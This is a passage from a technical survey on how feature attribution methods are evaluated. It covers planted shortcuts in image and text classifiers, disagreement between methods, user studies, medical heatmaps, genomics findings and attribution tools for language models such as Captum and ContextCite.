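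The network can also use the absence of a watermark as evidence for the negative class. Zhou and colleagues therefore count the whole region where a watermark could appear as correct, even in pictures without one. They measure the share of the total score, ignoring signs, that falls inside this region. This share should be close to 100 per cent.

The researchers trained 100 networks, 70 of which had a test accuracy above 95 per cent. None of the five methods they tested on these networks (the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and GradientSHAP) consistently placed close to 100 per cent of the attribution in the region. GradientSHAP did best, with an average of 69 per cent when the region covered 40 per cent of the picture. A random map would get 40 per cent. For most methods, the region's share did not grow as training made the network more accurate. GradientSHAP's share did grow for watermarks,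 but it was smaller for faint watermarks than for obvious ones, and people need the most help with the faint ones.

This measure is strict. Suppose a watermark covers 5 per cent of a picture and its pixels score five times as high as the others on average. The watermark would stand out in a heatmap, but its share of the total score would be only 21 per cent. The results therefore show that the maps spread credit over irrelevant pixels, but they do not show that a viewer would always overlook the watermark.

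In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues kept the original label with a probability r between 0.5 and 1, so the birds became partly informative. For r = 0.8, a network can reach 50 per cent accuracy with no information, at most 80 per cent using the birds alone, and 100 per cent using the alteration. Adding the alteration first raises accuracy by 50 points, and adding it after the birds raises it by at least 20. The alteration's Shapley value is the average of these two gains, which is at least 35 of the 50 points, or 70 per cent. Many maps gave the alteration a smaller share. This is weaker evidence against them, because the Shapley calculation divides up accuracy over many images, whereas a map explains one output.

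Zhou and colleagues also tested *attention weights*, which some text networks use to average their internal representations of the words. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The networks were over 97 per cent accurate, so they must have used the articles. But the articles, which made up 7.9 per cent of the words, received only 10.3 per cent of the attention on average over 11 training runs. One likely reason is that these networks mix information between neighbouring words before applying attention, so the representation of "beer" can contain information about the article in front of it.

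*Rationale models*, which select a few words and classify the text from those words alone, selected the articles almost perfectly. But when only the articles in one half of each review matched the label, the models also selected some from the other half, which would mislead a reader into thinking those articles mattered.

### Planted words in text classifiers

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted words in two collections of film reviews and a collection of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They used three kinds of shortcut:

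- a single word that gives away the label;
- a word that gives away the label only if a certain other word is also present;
- a pair of words whose order gives away the label.

They enlarged each collection by 20 per cent by adding examples with a shortcut. For the two-word shortcuts, they also inserted one of the words alone into some ordinary examples, so that the network had to look for both. The trained networks were at least 99.7 per cent accurate on new texts with the shortcut, while networks trained on the original data did no better than guessing on the same texts. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points on average, so the networks trained with shortcuts still learned the real task.

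Bastings and colleagues measured precision, the share of the top-ranked words that belong to the shortcut. They used the top word for the single-word shortcut and the top two words for the others. The table gives the average precision over the three collections, in per cent.

| Method | BERT: single word | BERT: word in context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: single word | LSTM: word in context | LSTM: ordered pair |
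|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the vector | 99 | 95 | 99 | 77 | 51 | 53 |
| Gradient, mean of the vector | 41 | 42 | 42 | 37 | 33 | 36 |
| Input × gradient | 43 | 45 | 43 | 100 | 60 | 87 |
| Integrated Gradients, best baseline | 80 | 57 | 60 | 100 | 78 | 86 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 99 | 75 | 75 | 100 | 78 | 77 |

The best method for BERT was among the worst for the LSTM. Input × gradient was perfect for single words in the LSTM but found fewer than half of the planted words in BERT. A method that worked for single words didn't always work for pairs. On the longer film reviews, the precision of input × gradient for the LSTM fell from 100 per cent for a single word to 35 per cent for a word in context.

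The top two rows differ only in how they turn the gradient for a word's embedding into one score. If the gradient is (0.5, −0.5), its length is 0.71 but its mean is 0, because the two parts cancel. Bastings and colleagues suggest that this cancellation explains why other researchers, who used the mean in an earlier experiment, found the planted word only 12 to 13 per cent of the time.

For BERT, Integrated Gradients generally did best when it used the embedding of a special mask token as the baseline and explained the logit instead of the probability. Raising the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference. LIME needed about 1,000 altered copies of each long text to work well.

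With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients had the same precision as input × gradient, to two decimal places, in all nine BERT tests. That would be surprising in a network as nonlinear as BERT, so the code may contain an error.

Bastings and colleagues recommend the length of the gradient for finding simple word shortcuts in BERT. Their experiment supports this strongly, but they trained each network only once. The length also has no sign, so it can show that the output is sensitive to a word but not which class the word favours.

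### Flaws that nobody suspects

In all these experiments, the researchers knew where to look. Zhou and colleagues note that an engineer who already suspects a watermark can more simply run the model on pictures with and without it and compare the predictions. Attribution would be most useful for finding flaws that nobody has thought of.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted one of three signals (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) in one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or photographs of dogs. To check whether a network relied on the signal, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They called the network "spurious" if it then assigned more than 85 per cent of these images to the class associated with the signal, and "normal"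 if it did so for fewer than 10 per cent for every signal and class.

The tests covered the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation. The table gives the structural similarity (SSIM) between the Integrated Gradients map for an image containing the signal and an ideal map that highlights only the signal.

| Signal and network | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
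| Tag, spurious network | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Tag, normal network | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Blur, spurious network | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.31 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they often highlighted it almost as much when the network didn't. For dogs, the normal network's gradient map was slightly closer to the ideal map (SSIM 0.76) than the spurious network's was (0.71). An engineer could therefore wrongly conclude that a normal network relies on the tag. Part of the similarity may come from the large areas that are blank in both maps, which SSIM also counts.

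All four methods did poorly with blur. This result is less certain than it looks, because another table in the paper's appendix lists values between 0.49 and 0.92 for what seems to be the same comparison on hand X-rays. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

Adebayo and colleagues simulated an engineer who doesn't know about the signal by comparing the maps of spurious and normal networks on images without it. For the tag, the SSIM was between 0.32 and 0.42 for every method except guided backpropagation, for which it was at least 0.64. They conclude that the methods would not reveal the flaw. However, values below about 0.4 mean that the maps looked quite different, which could in principle be a warning. This difference is hard to interpret without knowing how much the maps of two normal networks differ. An engineer with only one network also could not make the comparison.

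*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a measure that applies to all types of explanation and reaches a more optimistic conclusion, arguing that some of them may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations. But even if a measure can detect a difference between networks, a person looking at a heatmap might not notice it.

The 2022 study also tested this with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They rated dog-breed classifiers on the same scale from 1 to 5, and only some received a warning about possible spurious signals. One group saw SmoothGrad maps, and another saw results from TCAV, which measures how much a class score depends on a concept the user has defined with example pictures. The table gives the median ratings for these groups and for a control group that saw only predictions.

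| What participants saw | Normal network, no warning | Spurious network, no warning | Spurious network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Without a warning, no group clearly rejected the spurious network, though the SmoothGrad group rated it one point lower than the control group did, so the maps seem to have raised some doubt. With a warning, only the TCAV group rejected it. TCAV can test only concepts that someone has thought to define, so it is little help with unsuspected signals.

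Adebayo and colleagues conclude that attribution can confirm a visible signal if the user looks at images that contain it and computes attributions for the class associated with it. Someone who doesn't suspect the signal meets these conditions only by chance. For example, if the signal is a tag that appears in 2 per cent of the images, a person who checks heatmaps for 20 random images has a 67 per cent chance of seeing no tagged images.

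### Networks with hand-written weights

*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) is a package for testing attribution methods. It includes small networks with weights set by hand, because training always leaves some doubt about what a network has learned. Each of these networks has one simple behaviour, such as a feature that cancels another or a feature whose weight depends on a category. The idea comes from unit tests in software engineering, which check one function of a program at a time. The package also contains image and text tests with trained networks. Running common methods through the package revealed an implementation discrepancy in a popular attribution library.

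Even with hand-written weights, the correct scores can depend on which output the method explains. In one test, some features add the same amount to every logit. Srinivas and Fleuret pointed out that such a change leaves the class probabilities unchanged. Lee and colleagues expect a method to give these features no credit, which is correct when it explains a probability but not when it explains a single logit.

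Another test uses features for which zero is a meaningful value, such as heart rate. Lee and colleagues want such a feature to get a nonzero score when its value is zero. Integrated Gradients must give it a score of zero if the baseline is also zero, but can give it a large score if the baseline is a normal heart rate of 70. The test therefore partly evaluates the choice of baseline.

The package also has expected scores for the logical functions AND and OR. Writing a network's weights by hand determines what it computes, but not how to divide credit between features that work together. For OR, which is the "either" network again, both (½, ½) and (1, 0) satisfy completeness, so the expected answer depends on choosing one way to divide credit. For other logical formulas, the package provides no correct scores and measures infidelity instead.

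### Are planted features too simple?

Unlike natural features, planted ones usually predict the label perfectly, and most occupy a clear place in the input. The words that Bastings and colleagues planted were also new to the network's vocabulary, so they had no other meaning. Natural spurious signals can be much less distinct. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) mention a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner, which may leave traces all over an X-ray.

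Natural shortcuts in text can also depend on grammar. *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction* (2022), which searches for shortcuts in ordinary data sets, points out that a heatmap highlights words but does not show how they are connected. Bastings and colleagues chose word shortcuts partly because heatmaps can display them, so their tests favour attribution methods.

The two-word shortcuts address part of the objection because they resemble a natural case. Classifiers trained on film reviews learn to rely on ratings such as "3 out of 10" and largely ignore the rest of the review. No single word in such a rating determines the label, and the word order matters. Most methods did worse on the two-word shortcuts than on single words, which suggests that they would do even worse on more complicated natural shortcuts.

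Because planted features are simple, good results on them are weaker evidence than bad ones. A method that finds an obvious planted word may still miss subtle patterns, but it is unlikely to be reliable for those patterns if it misses even the word. The bad results for images need more caution because some of the image tests are unusual in other ways. For example, Zhou and colleagues expect a map to highlight the place where a watermark is missing, which an engineer looking for a flaw would rarely need.

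Attribution has also revealed flaws that nobody planted. LIME exposed the classifier that relied on "Posting" in message headers, and Bastings and colleagues mention an image classifier that recognised horses by a watermark. Both signals were visible and confined to a small part of the input, like the planted features that methods find most easily. These cases prove that attribution can reveal such flaws, but not how often it does, because nobody can count the flaws that investigators overlooked.

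Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an attribution method on the developer's own data before using it to analyse a real model. The developer plants a feature in the data, trains a network that has to use it, and checks whether the method finds it. Using their own data makes the test more relevant to the real model, but the developer still has to guess what kind of feature to plant.

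## Evidence from practitioners, users and medical images

Unlike an experimenter who has planted a feature, people who use attribution at work don't know what a method should find, so many of them apply several methods to the same prediction and compare the results. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at technology and finance companies in the United States to learn how often the results conflict (*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, 2022).

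Of the 25 people interviewed, 22 said that they almost always use several methods to explain one prediction, and 21 had often seen methods disagree. Most counted it as a disagreement if the methods named different top features (21 people), gave a top feature opposite signs (19) or put the top features in a different order (18). Differences in the size of the scores hardly mattered to them, because 24 thought that scores from different methods are not numerically comparable. The interviews show that disagreement is a familiar problem, but they relied on memory and can't be used to estimate what share of predictions it affects.

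### Six measures of disagreement

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures of how closely two methods agree, for example when both explain why a model refused a loan. Each measure is 1 for complete agreement.

| | Debt | Income | Age | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Method B | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.3 | 0.1 |

The first four measures look only at the top features by magnitude, here the top three.

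- *Feature agreement* is the share of top features that both methods name: 1.
- *Rank agreement* is the share that both put in the same position: ⅓, because only debt keeps its place.
- *Sign agreement* is the share that both name with the same sign: ⅔.
- *Signed rank agreement* requires the same position and the same sign: ⅓.
- *Rank correlation* compares the order of all the features: 0.8.
- *Pairwise rank agreement* is the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order: ⅚.

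The researchers then compared the gradient, input × gradient, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, LIME and KernelSHAP. They tested the methods on models that predicted criminal defendants' risk scores (using the COMPAS data set, with seven features), credit risk, the topics of news articles and the contents of photographs.

On a neural network for COMPAS, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and input × gradient agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients. The first two methods agreed much less with the second two. Of the 15 possible pairs of methods, 14 had a negative rank correlation for some defendants, meaning that one method tended to rank low the features that the other ranked high.

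Han and colleagues' approximation framework predicts this grouping, because the gradient and SmoothGrad describe the model's slope around the input, while the other two methods use scaled-down copies of the input. The two-investment example showed that the two groups can give different rankings even for a linear model, without an error in either ranking.

The results for news and photographs varied widely.

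| Data | Methods compared | Measure | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | Gradient and input × gradient | Feature agreement, top 11 words | 0.61 |
| News | Most pairs | Rank agreement, top 11 words | below 0.1 |
| News | LIME and the other methods | Average rank correlation | 0.27 |
| News | KernelSHAP and the other methods | Average rank correlation | 0.11 |
| Photographs, divided into segments | LIME and KernelSHAP | Rank correlation | 0.90 |
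| Photographs, pixel by pixel | Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad | Rank correlation | 0.001 |

Krishna and colleagues treat a feature agreement below 0.75 as a non-trivial disagreement, but the agreement expected by chance differs between their datasets. For COMPAS, they compared the top five of seven features, so two random rankings would have an average agreement of 0.71 and could never fall below 0.6. For news, they compared the top 11 words, which make up about a quarter of a text, so random rankings would average about 0.25.

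Rank agreement, by contrast, is very strict. If one method puts an extra word first and otherwise keeps the other method's order, 10 of the top 11 words are the same, but the rank agreement is 0 because none of them is in the same position. Two methods can therefore score below 0.1 and still highlight mostly the same words.

### How practitioners chose between conflicting scores

Krishna and colleagues also ran an online study with 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from industry. (The paper's introduction gives the number as 24.) Each person saw five pairs of bar charts, and each pair showed how two different methods explained the same COMPAS prediction. The participants said how far the charts agreed and, if they saw any disagreement, which chart they would rely on.

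In 68 per cent of the answers, participants thought that the charts mostly or completely disagreed. The researchers picked the charts to cover various levels of agreement, so this figure doesn't show how often disagreement occurs in practice. For most pairs there was no consensus about which method to trust, but some methods were more popular than others. When KernelSHAP was one of the conflicting methods, participants chose it 66.7 per cent of the time.

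The researchers ended by asking participants how they resolve such conflicts in their own work. In 86 per cent of responses, participants either described an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do. A few mentioned measuring faithfulness.

Nobody knew the correct scores in this study, so it can't show that the participants chose badly. Someone who always picks KernelSHAP may be right to do so, if a Shapley value answers their question. But it is worrying that so few participants referred to a question at all.

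### When methods answer different questions

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, reproduced the disagreement on COMPAS and attribute it mainly to differences in what the methods measure, not to differences in quality. They use artificial data in which the outcome, apart from noise, is

F = x₁ + x₂ + x₃² + x₄.

The features are independent, with averages of 0, 2, 0.5 and 0.4. For the input (1, 2, 1, 1), F = 5, and the exact scores are easy to calculate by hand.

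| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zeros | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of averages | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| Shapley values, averaged over the data | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

Three different features rank first across the rows of this table, and every row is correct. x₂ contributes 2 relative to a baseline of zero but nothing relative to its average, which is also 2. x₃ scores zero in the last row because the average of x₃² over the data is exactly 1. The function has no interactions and the data has no correlations, so the reference point alone can cause much of the disagreement between methods.

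When methods explain the same quantity, *GRANITE* (2026) attributes their remaining disagreement to how they handle interactions and correlated features. It splits the data into regions where both effects are small, so that the methods agree better within each region. For example, if F = x₁x₂ and x₁ is either 0 or 1, then F is x₂ in the region where x₁ = 1. But x₁ is constant there and gets no credit, so the better agreement covers only how features affect F within the region.

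*XALIGN* (2026) recommends treating disagreement between methods as a source of insight into the model. For example, the "either" network has a gradient of (0, 0) but Integrated Gradients scores of (½, ½), and a user can infer from the difference that the output has saturated.

Even a single method can give conflicting maps when its settings change. In *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) studied a network that detects floods in satellite radar images. They replaced patches of the image and measured the effect on the predicted water, varying only the patches' shape, size and fill values. Some of the maps contradicted one another. Schlegel and Hänsch warn that fill values can have a physical meaning in radar images. Calm water usually appears dark, for instance, so a very dark patch may add water to the image instead of removing information.

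Explanations sometimes disagree because they come from different models. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared Shapley-based explanations from models that made the same prediction for the same case. Across 20 data sets, 76.8 per cent of the pairs of explanations differed in at least one of the top three features. In one comparison on census data, sex could be among the top three features for logistic regression but not for a tree ensemble, so an auditor's finding would depend on which model the company had chosen.

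Two top-three lists count as different, though, even if they differ in only one feature. Two random rankings of 14 features would have the same top three in one of 364 cases and would share none of them in 45 per cent of cases, whereas only 8 per cent of the actual pairs shared none. The models thus relied on partly similar features, and the differences between them may be real.

### Telling a real conflict from a difference in settings

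Sarpong and Commey proposed their checks of settings and approximation error for cases like these, in which two attribution methods disagree. The procedure below builds on those checks by adding a question at the start and an experiment at the end.

1. Write down a question that has a testable answer, such as "How far would the output fall if this word were missing?"
2. Drop any method that doesn't address that question. Give the others the same model, target output, features, baseline and value function.
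3. Rerun each method with other random seeds and with more steps or samples. Ignore differences between methods that are no larger than the differences between runs.
4. If the methods still disagree about a feature, change that feature in the input and run the model. Try more than one replacement value, and also change the feature together with others that might be redundant.

On the "maximum" network, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value still differ after the third step. The fourth step shows that x₂ alone gives an output of 1 and that removing x₂ from the full input does not change the output. Both methods are consistent with these facts and differ only in how they divide credit, which a user who knows the facts may no longer need to do.

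### Whether attribution helps its users

Agreement between methods would be of little value if people misread the scores. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists use SHAP and an interpretable model on data with common faults, then surveyed 197 more. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Some took the existence of a chart as a reason to believe the model was sound. The study had no comparison group without the tools, so it can't show whether the tools did more harm than good.

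Attribution helped in an early experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues (2016). They deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, then showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing LIME explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The flaw was large and visible, like the backgrounds in the dog-breed debugging study. The same students also answered both times, so some may have looked harder the second time.

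Later experiments used larger groups and harder tasks. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The Effectiveness of Feature Attribution Methods and Its Correlation with Automatic Evaluation Scores*, asked 320 lay people and 11 experts to decide whether a classifier's label for a photograph was right. Attribution maps helped no more than showing similar photographs from the training data. On dog breeds, which are hard for people to tell apart, people with attribution maps did worse than the classifier alone. The maps' scores on automatic tests correlated only weakly with how well people performed using them.

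In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022) tested four kinds of visual explanation, including Grad-CAM, with nearly 1,000 participants. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for several possible labels and had to pick the right one. The explanations made people trust even incorrect predictions, and people struggled to tell the right label from the others.

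In both experiments, participants judged single predictions. A faithful map can be useless for that, because a network may rely on the right part of a dog and still predict the wrong breed. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) tested a different use in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. Their 1,150 participants first studied a classifier's decisions, with or without attribution maps, and then predicted its output for new images.

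The effect depended on the task. Maps helped people discover that a husky-and-wolf classifier relied on the background and learn how another classifier identified leaves. They did not help people understand a classifier's mistakes on ImageNet photographs. A likely reason is that the first two classifiers followed rules that a person could see repeatedly in the same kind of place, while the ImageNet errors had no such common pattern.

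Most participants in these experiments were lay people who worked briefly with an unfamiliar classifier. An engineer who works on one model for months might learn more from the maps, or might come to trust them too much.

### Heatmaps and radiologists' markings

Heatmaps have been popular in medicine. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence on Medical Images*, a 2023 survey by da Silva, Arrais and colleagues, covers 32 studies, several of which use Grad-CAM or LIME to mark the suspected disease. The survey suggests that doctors will trust a pneumonia detector less if its diagnosis comes without an explanation. But if heatmaps also increase trust in wrong predictions, as they did in HIVE, greater trust helps only when the heatmap is faithful and the doctor can use it.

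*Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2021) compared saliency maps from eight methods with experts' markings on chest X-rays. One data set covered pneumothorax, a leak of air into the space around the lung, and the other covered pneumonia. The researchers also trained networks directly on the markings to locate the disease. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every pixel inside the marking scores higher than every pixel outside it.

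| Disease | Eight attribution methods | Network trained to locate the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 0.024 to 0.224 | 0.404 |
| Pneumonia | 0.160 to 0.519 | 0.596 |

Five of the eight methods also failed a weight-randomisation test on the pneumothorax data, and two failed it on the pneumonia data. Every method failed at least one of the study's criteria, which included whether the maps stayed similar after retraining or a change of network architecture.

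*Benchmarking Saliency Methods for Chest X-ray Interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven attribution methods with radiologists. One group of radiologists outlined ten kinds of abnormality, and a second group outlined the same images to show how closely experts agree. All seven methods overlapped with the first group's outlines significantly less than the second group did. Grad-CAM generally came closest. It fell furthest short of the radiologists on abnormalities that were small or had complex shapes, and its maps were more accurate when the network was more confident.

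These results are good evidence against using a heatmap to show a doctor where the disease is, but weaker evidence about faithfulness, because a mismatch can have at least three causes.

- The network may rely on something other than the disease, such as a hospital tag. A faithful map should then miss the radiologist's outline.
- The method may misrepresent a network that does look at the disease.
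- The two may mark different amounts of the image. A network may need only the edge of an abnormality, while the radiologist outlines all of it.

Coarse maps make the third problem worse. If a Grad-CAM cell is 37 pixels wide and the abnormality is a square of 20 by 20 pixels, a map that highlights the right cell covers 1,369 pixels, of which 400 show the abnormality. The usual measure of overlap, the shared area divided by the combined area, would be 0.29.

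An experiment can often separate the first two causes. Suppose the heatmap highlights a tag and the radiologist marks part of the lung. The tester replaces one region at a time with the same region from a healthy patient's X-ray and runs the network after each change. If only replacing the tag lowers the output, the map was right and the network has a fault. If only replacing the lung region lowers it, the map was wrong. If neither change lowers it, the network may be using both regions, so the tester should replace them together.

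The same ambiguity affects the comparison between architectures. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) points out that maps from the Inception v3 network were more useful in Arun and colleagues' study than maps from DenseNet-121, and that agreement between architectures was consistently low. Two networks may use different parts of an X-ray, so their maps should differ if they do. Neither X-ray study measured whether doctors make better diagnoses with heatmaps, which is the result that matters most to patients.

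### Findings that experiments confirmed

Regulatory genomics, the study of how DNA controls gene activity, has an advantage over radiology because biologists can change individual letters of DNA in living cells and see whether the letters that a method highlights have an effect.

In *Base-Resolution Models of Transcription-Factor Binding Reveal Soft Motif Syntax*, Avsec, Weilert and colleagues (2021) trained the original BPNet to predict where four proteins bind to DNA in mouse stem cells. They computed DeepLIFT scores for the DNA letters and grouped the high-scoring stretches into recurring patterns. The spacing of the patterns suggested that one of the proteins, Nanog, tends to bind at sites about one turn of the DNA helix apart.

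The researchers then ran the network on artificial sequences that contained two patterns at various distances. Some proteins appeared to help others bind without receiving the same help in return. To test this, they edited single letters in the cells' DNA, and the changes in binding supported the prediction.

The experiment confirms the combined process of training, attribution and follow-up runs, so it isn't a direct test of DeepLIFT. Attribution narrowed the search. A sequence of 1,000 letters allows 3,000 single-letter changes but about 4.5 million two-letter changes, and the researchers used the patterns to choose which combinations to try.

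*DeepSTARR Predicts Enhancer Activity from DNA Sequence and Enables the De Novo Design of Synthetic Enhancers* (de Almeida, Reiter and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger test. Enhancers are stretches of DNA that increase a gene's activity. The scores suggested that identical copies of a pattern can differ greatly in importance, depending on the letters next to them and the distance to other patterns. The researchers measured the activity of more than 40,000 natural and mutated enhancers from flies and humans, and the results supported this.

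*AlphaGenome* (2025), a paper on a much larger DNA model from Google DeepMind, examines mutations near the gene TAL1 in a form of leukaemia. The researchers used feature ablation, changing the DNA letters one at a time and measuring the model's output, and this highlighted a new binding site for a protein called MYB. Biologists already knew this mechanism, so the case shows that the model and the method can recover a true explanation when researchers know what to look for.

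Readers also can't tell from published successes how many highlighted patterns failed in the laboratory. DNA suits attribution unusually well because its patterns are short, recur in thousands of sequences and keep their meaning when their position changes. A shadow on an X-ray has none of these properties, so success in genomics is a poor guide to how heatmaps will perform in radiology.

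## Attribution for language models

A language model writes its reply one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The methods from earlier sections still apply, but the quantities they rely on are harder to define. A token can't be changed gradually the way a pixel can be faded to black, because no token lies halfway between "Florida" and "Washington". Someone also has to turn the whole reply into one number before a method can explain it. Meaning also depends on combinations of words. In "not bad", removing "not" reverses the opinion, and removing "bad" leaves nothing to reverse. Most methods already found pairs less reliably than single words in the tests with planted words.

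### How Captum scores a reply

Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, describe the tools that Captum added for this purpose in version 0.7. The target output is the log-probability of the reply. A reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

log p(reply | prompt) = Σᵢ log p(tokenᵢ | prompt, token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁).

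Suppose the two tokens of a reply have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2. Their log-probabilities sum to −0.69 − 1.61 = −2.30. If replacing a word in the prompt lowers the first probability to 0.25, the sum falls to −3.00 and ablation gives the word a score of 0.69, the logarithm of 2. A score of 0.69 always means that the reply is twice as probable with the original word as with its replacement.

Captum measures how probable the original reply remains after each change to the prompt, not what the model would have written instead. If the user doesn't supply a reply, Captum explains the model's most likely one. Users can also have Captum measure another function of the output probabilities, such as their entropy, which is higher when the probabilities are more evenly spread.

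The paper's main example is the prompt "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include". The user turns it into a template with five slots and gives each slot a replacement value, called a baseline: Sarah for Dave, Seattle for Palm Coast, WA for FL, doctor for lawyer, and Her for His. These baselines keep the altered prompts close to ordinary English, whereas replacing only the token "Palm" would produce the name of a city that doesn't exist.

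Replacing one slot at a time can still produce odd prompts, such as "Dave lives in Seattle, FL". Miglani and colleagues therefore suggest grouping the city with the state and the name with the pronoun, so that each pair changes together and gets one score. Grouping also reduces the number of possible prompts from 32 to 8.

The replacement determines what a score means. With "doctor" as the baseline, the score for "lawyer" measures how the two words differ in their effect on the model's output. If the model associates golf with both professions, the score can be close to zero even though the profession matters a lot. Captum can also draw replacements from a list, such as common first names, so that the score depends less on any one replacement.

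Miglani and colleagues used Shapley sampling to explain the reply "playing golf, hiking, and cooking." The last column and last row of the table are sums of their scores.

| Slot | Golf | Hiking | Cooking | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | 0.466 | −0.264 | −0.452 | −0.250 |
| Palm Coast | 1.081 | −0.876 | −0.270 | −0.065 |
| FL | 0.607 | −0.362 | −0.351 | −0.106 |
| lawyer | 0.758 | −0.197 | 0.033 | 0.595 |
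| His | 0.222 | −0.065 | −0.258 | −0.101 |
| Sum | 3.134 | −1.764 | −1.297 | 0.073 |

The paper describes these numbers as effects on the probability, but a single feature cannot change a probability by more than 1, so they must be effects on the log-probability. By completeness, the five slots together make golf about 23 times as probable as the replacement values do, and hiking about a sixth as probable. These effects nearly cancel over all three hobbies, so a user who saw only the scores for the whole reply would conclude that the city hardly matters, although it has the largest effect on two of the three.

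The score for hiking is also calculated with golf already in the reply. A negative score therefore means only that Palm Coast makes the model less likely to name hiking next, not that the model doesn't associate Palm Coast with hiking.

Miglani and colleagues point out that "Dave" and "His" raise the likelihood of "golf" and lower that of "cooking", which could reflect a gender bias. One prompt is weak evidence of bias, but the template makes it easy to repeat the test with other names, cities and jobs.

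In a second application, a model classified a favourable film review, and the features were four worked examples in the prompt. The baseline was the prompt without examples. All four examples had negative scores for the answer "Positive", and the only positive example had the most negative score, −0.275. The experiment measured the model's confidence in one answer to one review, so it doesn't show that the examples make the model less accurate.

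Gradient-based methods apply layer attribution to the embeddings. According to Ecosyste.ms, since Captum 0.8.0 perturbation-based methods can use key-value caching, which stores the model's intermediate results for earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for each new token.

### Image segments

Captum's tutorial *Image Segment Attribution for Multi-Modal LLMs* applies feature ablation to Gemma 4, a 31-billion-parameter Google model that accepts pictures as well as text. The model describes a photograph of a light teal Volkswagen Beetle in front of a yellow wall with two brown doors. Captum covers one segment of the picture at a time with a fixed colour and measures the change in the log-probability of each reply token. The user can then draw a heatmap for the whole reply or for selected tokens.

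The tutorial divides the photograph into a grid of 20 equal cells and, separately, into 14 segments that follow the outlines of objects. Another model, SAM 2, finds the segments. A grid cell that hides only part of the car may get a low score, as may a small window in occlusion.

Heatmaps for single tokens need careful interpretation. Once the reply contains "Volkswagen", "Beetle" may be a likely next token even if the car is hidden, so the heatmap for "Beetle" could be nearly blank. The tutorial avoids this by adding the scores for the two tokens. It does not test whether the heatmaps are faithful.

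### Finding the sentences behind a statement

When a language model answers a question about documents, *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) scores each sentence of the documents for its effect on a statement in the reply. These scores differ from citations, which are supposed to support the statement. If the model misreads a sentence and makes a false claim, the sentence caused the claim but doesn't support it.

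ContextCite works as follows.

1. Split the documents into sentences.
2. Delete a random selection of sentences, with every selection equally likely, and record the probability p of the original statement. Repeat this at least 32 times.
3. Convert each p into log(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value, while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1.
4. Fit a weighted sum to the results with the lasso, and use the coefficients as scores.

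This is close to LIME with equal weights for all altered copies. In one example, 32 copies were enough to score 98 sentences, whereas deleting each sentence separately would take 98 runs. Ordinary regression cannot determine 98 scores from 32 results. The lasso can still give a good fit because it sets most scores to zero, and most statements depend on only a few sentences.

Fitting scores to combinations of deletions also gives different results from deleting one sentence at a time when sentences are redundant. Suppose two sentences both contain the answer, and p is 0.9 if either is present and 0.1 if neither is. Deleting one leaves p unchanged, so ablation gives both a score of 0. A fit to all four combinations, without the lasso's penalty, gives each sentence 2.2. These scores correctly add up to the effect of deleting both, but the fit also wrongly predicts a large drop when only one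 is missing.

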